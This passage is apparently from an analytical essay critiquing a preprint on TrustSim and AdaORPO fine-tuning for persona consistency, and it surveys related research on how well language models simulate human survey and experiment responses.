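| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 95.2 |

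The three weakest models improved by 7 to 9 points on each question type. The two large Llama models improved by 1 to 2 points, partly because they had little room to improve. The gains are more even when measured as a share of each model's failures. AdaORPO removed 16% to 31% of failures in every case except Qwen-2.5-72B on open-ended questions, where it removed 3%.

Ratings improved less, by 0.04 to 0.11 on the five-point scale. GLM-4's share of satisfactory responses to the open-ended questions rose by 7.5 percentage points, but its average rating rose only from 4.08 to 4.15. If all of that rise came from the newly satisfactory responses, they would have gained about one point each on average, so many of them may have been only slightly below satisfactory before.

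Training Mistral-7B with AdaORPO also helped less than switching to a better model would have. After the training, Mistral-7B passed 71% of the open-ended questions, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, passed 86% without any extra training.

### How much comes from the adaptive rate?

AdaORPO beat plain ORPO in 13 of the 14 comparisons, but never by more than 1.5 points, and by 0.7 on average. The exception was Qwen-2.5-72B on self-report questions, where AdaORPO did 1.2 points worse. Huang and co-authors conclude that the results "consistently demonstrate" the value of the adaptive rate, and don't discuss the exception.

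On a test of about 370 items, a difference of 1.5 points amounts to five or six answers. A satisfaction rate of 80% has a standard error of about 2.1 points at that size. The comparison between the two methods is somewhat more precise than this, because both face the same items. Even so, if they received different verdicts on a tenth of the items, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{370}} \approx 0.016$$

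or 1.6 points, which is more than any of the 14 differences.

If each comparison were an independent coin toss, AdaORPO would win 13 or more of the 14 by luck about once in 1,100 tries. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because all the models share the same test items and the two question types share the same characters. The pattern is mild evidence that AdaORPO differed from ORPO in practice, and so that the scaling factor was the rating. If so, the higher learning rate is the most likely explanation for the small advantage. There is also no sign of repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary when only the random order of the examples changes.

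### Are the larger gains real?

The gains are probably real for the weaker models, but the preprint doesn't state whether the scores before training cover the same test half as the scores after it. The gains quoted in its text match the differences from the original scores, which came from all 740 items. If those scores were the baselines, part of each gain could come from the test half being easier than the full set.

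GLM-4's score on a random half of the data would typically differ from its score on the full set by about 1.6 points, so its gains of 6.6 and 7.5 points are far too large to come from the split alone. For the two large Llama models, the typical difference is about 0.9 points, and three of their four gains are only 1.1 points, which the split could explain. An easy test half would also raise all seven models' scores at once, so improvement in every model is weaker evidence than it seems. Scoring the untrained models on the test half would settle the question without any new training.

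The strong models also had very little training data. Llama-3.1-70B fails about 6% of questions, so half the dataset should yield about 22 failures per question type, or 44 training pairs in all. Any prompt that every model failed would reduce that number. Mistral-7B would have about 260 pairs. For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained their Mistral-7B models on about 61,000 examples.

With 44 pairs, a batch size of 8 and 20 epochs, Llama-3.1-70B would train for only about 110 steps and see every pair 20 times, which is enough repetition for a model of its size to memorize the answers. So few examples probably taught it little about role-play in general, and a gain of about 1 point doesn't suggest otherwise.

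### The stockbroker of 1928

Huang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a 35-year-old New York stockbroker in 1928, at the height of the boom, who is asked for his views on the stock market and its prospects.

Before training, GLM-4's broker is exhilarated by the boom but has a "nagging feeling of caution". He worries about people who buy shares with borrowed money, has heard rumors that shares are overvalued and thinks the market is at a crossroads. GPT-4o rated this a 3, on the grounds that the doubts sounded like modern hindsight. The model's knowledge of the 1929 crash leaks into the character, much as calculus leaks into the simulated fifth grader.

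After training, the broker is "overwhelmingly positive". He talks about a new era in which the old rules no longer apply, tells clients to buy and hold, and treats every dip as a chance to buy more. GPT-4o rated this a 5.

The trained response is clearly closer to the expected answer, which calls for complete confidence in endless growth. But it may not deserve a 5, the grade for a complete match, because the broker still promises to "keep an ear to the ground for any signs of change". GPT-4o also praises a line about stocks "soaring higher than a flapper's hemline" that does not appear in the response as printed, though the preprint abridges the response and may have cut it.

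One example can't show how typical the change is, and the preprint doesn't specify whether this item was in the training half or the test half. If a bullish broker had appeared 20 times in GLM-4's training, we would expect the improvement.

### What the experiment leaves out

Huang and co-authors introduce AdaORPO as a remedy for inconsistency, but their text gives no inconsistency rate after training. Higher satisfaction rates do lower the maximum possible inconsistency rate. By the formula in the previous section, GLM-4's rate could have been as high as 50% before training and can be no higher than 36% after it. Its actual rate may still have risen, because when a model that used to fail both questions about a character learns to pass one of them, a consistent item becomes inconsistent. The loss does not reward agreement between the two answers, since each training pair concerns a single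 question.

The experiment also did not test the models outside TrustSim. The same eight students wrote the training and test items to the same guidelines, so a model could learn patterns specific to the dataset, such as its bias toward extreme characters, without improving at simulation elsewhere. A model that has learned to drop all caution might exaggerate when playing a more ordinary stockbroker. Huang and co-authors did not check whether training for 20 epochs on so few examples damaged the models' other abilities.

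A comparison with supervised fine-tuning alone would also have been informative. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the failed responses may contribute so little that training only on the better responses would work just as well.

Another approach is to train on real people's responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and found that fine-tuning on individual responses made simulations of experiments meaningfully more accurate. AdaORPO's better responses all come from other language models, so it can bring a model closer to GPT-4o's portrayal of a 1928 stockbroker, but not necessarily closer to how a real stockbroker would have responded.

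## Does staying in character make a model a good stand-in for people?

Staying in character does not make a model a good stand-in for people, though many simulations require it, and Huang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They warn that unreliable simulations could mislead scientists and policymakers, and they describe language models as tools to "assist, rather than replace" human understanding and expertise. They also avoid drawing firm conclusions about human behavior from simulations alone, and call for human oversight in sensitive settings such as courts and health care.

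Huang and co-authors acknowledge several limits of current models. A model can contradict itself when the wording of a question changes, lose its persona in a long interaction, lack grounding in the real world, and repeat biases from its training data. TrustSim measures only the contradictions. Its single-turn items can't show whether a model loses its persona over time. It also doesn't test for bias, and some of its expected answers may reward biased responses.

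### A good character and a realistic person

The students who built TrustSim wrote the expected answers, so a high score means that a model's idea of a character agrees with theirs. This does little harm when the persona determines the answer, as with a Japanese pupil who has just started learning English and will have a small vocabulary. But some rich men would surely keep $100 that someone had dropped, and a model playing one of them would fail an item built on Huang and colleagues' example of the honest rich man.

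Relying on a stereotype can make a simulation more or less accurate. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, point out that 90% of Fortune 500 executives in 2024 were men, so a simulation with equal numbers of male and female executives would be wrong. A simulation in which most American pharmacists were men would also be wrong, because 60% of them are now women. Telling these cases apart requires data on real people, which TrustSim does not include.

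Allowing only one right answer per character also penalizes realistic variety. Suppose 70% of real students who fit the shy student's description would cope alone and 30% would seek help. The table compares two ways of simulating them.

| Simulated students | Pass the TrustSim question | Match a given real student | Error in the group's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cope alone | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
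| 70% cope alone, chosen at random | 70% | 58% | 0 points |

The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real shares. The second group matches the real students' shares exactly, yet 30% of its members fail the test. It also predicts individuals less accurately ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$), because the best guess about someone you know little about is the most common answer.

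### Should a simulated person be consistent?

A perfectly consistent simulated person can be unrealistic, because real people say one thing and do another, and they may answer the same question differently a week later.

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had three models write 30-turn continuations of 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates. A judge model then scored the real and simulated continuations for consistency from 1 to 10. The real continuations averaged 5.2, while those from models with plain instructions averaged between 8.2 and 9.8, depending on the model and the number of turns it wrote at a time. The judge's consistency scores agreed with those of five human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

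Asking a model to be as inconsistent as people did not work well. When Kamoi and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to produce lapses such as misunderstandings and interruptions as often as people do, its score fell to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time. Fine-tuning it on human conversations brought the score to 5.3, but partly because the model repeated itself too much.

Their definition of consistency also covers factual errors and repetition, so the scores don't translate directly into TrustSim's inconsistency rate. But they suggest that the best inconsistency rate for a model is the human rate, which may not be zero. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often real people give conflicting answers to TrustSim's paired questions.

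This does not excuse every contradiction. A shy student might plan to ask for help and then lose their nerve, but a model that says it would cope alone and then writes a cheerful plan to find a tutor has more likely slipped back into its usual manner.

A test like TrustSim can still be useful for screening out models, though passing it doesn't prove that a model is realistic. A model that ignores its persona is a poor proxy whatever the human data show. For example, a researcher doesn't need to survey real fifth graders to reject a simulated one who solves calculus problems. TrustSim would have been a useful warning about GPT-3.5-turbo, but most of the 14 models would have passed with a cutoff of 80%.

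### How models compare with human subjects

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched each simulated person to a real one. They asked 391 British participants for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, then asked again after the participants had read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, played every participant. The models received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic, first answer and the same comments, and predicted the second answer.

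Five of the six models showed no detectable bias in either direction. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in that test, and the models' average errors were still large, between 0.64 and 0.90 points on the five-point scale. The models mostly gave too many neutral answers, and their answers changed more often than people's did but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings.

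The models did much worse when they had to guess the first answer from the rest of the persona. All six got the spread of first answers wrong, and their second answers then differed systematically from the human ones. Pohl and colleagues also tested three models without the demographic details, the personality scores or both, and this made no consistent difference to the results. In this study, the details that fill out a persona mattered far less than the person's current opinion.

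This is an example of the grounding problem that Huang and colleagues mention. It could get worse in a long simulation, because after the first round each character's current opinion comes from the model. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift", though their experiment covered only one round.

Predicting individuals accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the group either. Pei Wang, Lei Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on four tasks with responses from real people. Three tasks came from surveys on party preference, immigration and religion. The fourth used Chinese social media users' reactions to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. The researchers gave the models more and more of each person's profile, and tracked both the accuracy of individual predictions and the error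 in the predicted distribution of the group's responses.

Both measures generally improved, with diminishing returns. But in 18 of the 69 steps Huang and co-authors list for three of the models, or 26%, one measure improved while the other got worse. In one such step, more profile information made Qwen3-235B about 9% more accurate on individuals' views of immigration. It also made the model predict "quite good" for 44% of people, up from 35%, when only 31% had chosen that answer. The two measures don't usually conflict, and some of the 18 reversals are small enough to be noise. Still, a researcher who checks only one measure can miss a problem with the other.

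Simulating more people reduced the error in the group's distribution of answers only up to around 50 to 100 people, whereas larger samples of real answers kept getting closer to the true distribution. Simulating 10,000 people would therefore mostly give a more precise estimate of the model's biased answer.

The most encouraging of these comparisons with human data is in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, by Lei Wang, Yuanzi Li and colleagues (2026), who built a platform that designs and runs simulated experiments. In one experiment, a leader put 2, 5 or 8 tokens into a shared pot, either voluntarily or because the rules forced that amount. Followers saw this and chose how many of their own ten tokens to contribute. Both the simulated followers and 120 human participants gave more when the leader gave more, and also gave more when the leader had no choice. The average contributions of models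 and humans correlated at 0.915.

That correlation rests on only six averages, one for each combination of amount and choice, so its standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.99. A correlation can also be high when effects differ in size. The leader's contribution had a stronger effect on the models than on the humans (coefficients of 0.79 and 0.49), while the leader's freedom to choose had a weaker one (0.10 and 0.25).

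The simulated responses also varied 20 to 300 times less than the human ones. If these figures are ratios of variances, a ratio of 100 would make the standard error ten times too small for a given sample size, so a trivial effect could look certain. Lei Wang and colleagues recommend including human participants in research on differences between people, reactions to other people's intentions, or extreme responses.

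### The same persona in a different format

TrustSim describes each character in only one way. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that the format of a description can change the outcome of an experiment. They simulated pairs of players in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Every player had the same persona, a strategic person who wants the highest payoff, but it was written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

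With GPT-5.2, players whose persona was written as a bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those whose persona was written as a paragraph. The gap was about as large in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the game's instructions had a smaller effect, and moral language increased cooperation. Changing how the players saw the history of the game made little difference.

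A test of persona fit could easily miss the effect of layout on cooperation. A judge could reasonably find a strategic player in character whether it cooperated to keep the other side cooperating or betrayed the other side every time. A researcher who used only one layout and one model could then mistake an effect of the layout for a finding about cooperation.

### Reasons for optimism

Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can overcome the five main obstacles: limited diversity, bias, sycophancy (eagerness to please the user), "alienness" (humanlike answers produced in unhumanlike ways) and poor generalization to new settings.

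They cite some strong results. Across 70 experiments on representative American samples, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjusting for measurement error. In another project, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted each person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Like the first answers in Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the interviews gave the model real information about each person.

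To reduce sycophancy, one remedy they propose is asking the model to predict people's responses as an expert would, without playing anyone, so it would not need to stay in character. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false leads.

Progress will be easier to judge with a shared measure based on human data. SimBench, which Hu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, asks models how a group's answers are distributed. Its basic score is

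$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P, Q)}{\text{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

where TVD is the total variation distance, $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ gives every answer an equal share. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than equal shares scores 0. The simulated students who all cope alone would get a perfect score on TrustSim but −50 here, because their error is 30 points and that of equal shares is 20. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by an average over each dataset, which keeps the score stable when people are evenly split.)

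The best of the 45 models tested on SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Newer models may do better. Llama-3.1-70B, which had the highest satisfaction rates on TrustSim, scored 16.6, while Qwen-2.5-72B scored 27.6 despite ranking tenth on TrustSim's open-ended questions. The two SimBench averages may cover slightly different questions, and two models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that one model can be better than another at staying in character and worse at predicting people.

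Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but lowered them on questions where people disagree most. AdaORPO could have a similar drawback, since it trains a model towards one approved response per prompt.

### Cheap checks before a human study

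Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, designed two checks for simulated opinion surveys that, like TrustSim, work without a large human sample. They applied the checks to nine models, and none passed both in full.

In an earlier version of the work, released in 2025, Neumann and colleagues had models rate how harmful various claims could be to certain groups, answering as a man, as a woman or from a neutral point of view. They checked the ratings in two ways. Logically, the neutral rating should fall between the men's and the women's, but Mistral-Large failed this check on every divisive topic. The second check compares the answers with what researchers already know. Men and women should differ on claims about abortion, but not on harmless statements such as "A circle is round."

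One version of GPT-3.5 showed the expected gap on abortion (2.1 rating points), but also a small gap on the harmless statements. GPT-4 showed no significant gap on either.

TrustSim has no equivalent of the harmless statements, because its builders kept only items on which the persona should change the answer. It can therefore detect when a persona affects a model's answers too little, but not when it affects every answer. TrustSim is otherwise broader, with ten subjects and open-ended answers, while Neumann and colleagues studied a single rating task and differences by gender. Both tests depend on researchers' expectations about people, but expecting two groups to differ is a safer assumption than expecting one particular answer from a character. Neumann and colleagues intend their checks as a first filter, with any model that passes then validated against human data.

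### What to check before using a model as a proxy

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu and colleagues reviewed representative simulation studies. Most of the studies compared their results with some real data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed how much the simulated responses varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

A researcher planning to use a model as a proxy could start with the cheaper checks:

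1. Ask the questions with and without the persona. The answers should change where the persona matters and stay the same where it doesn't.
2. Write the persona in several equivalent formats, run each one repeatedly, and try models from more than one developer. If the result depends on the format, it says more about the prompt than about people.
3. Work out which facts about a person best predict the answer, and take them from real data. For changes of opinion, that means starting with people's actual opinions.
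4. Put the same questions to a small sample of the people the model is supposed to represent. With 100 people, the standard error of a percentage is at most 5 points, which is enough to reveal large errors. Compare the spread of answers as well as the average, and check individual predictions separately from group totals.
5. In a simulation with many rounds, compare a single round with human behavior before relying on the final outcome.
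6. Match the claim to the evidence. Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests hypotheses, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a social process, and the strongest when it informs policy. If the simulated people vary too little, Wu and colleagues advise limiting conclusions to broad patterns in the group.
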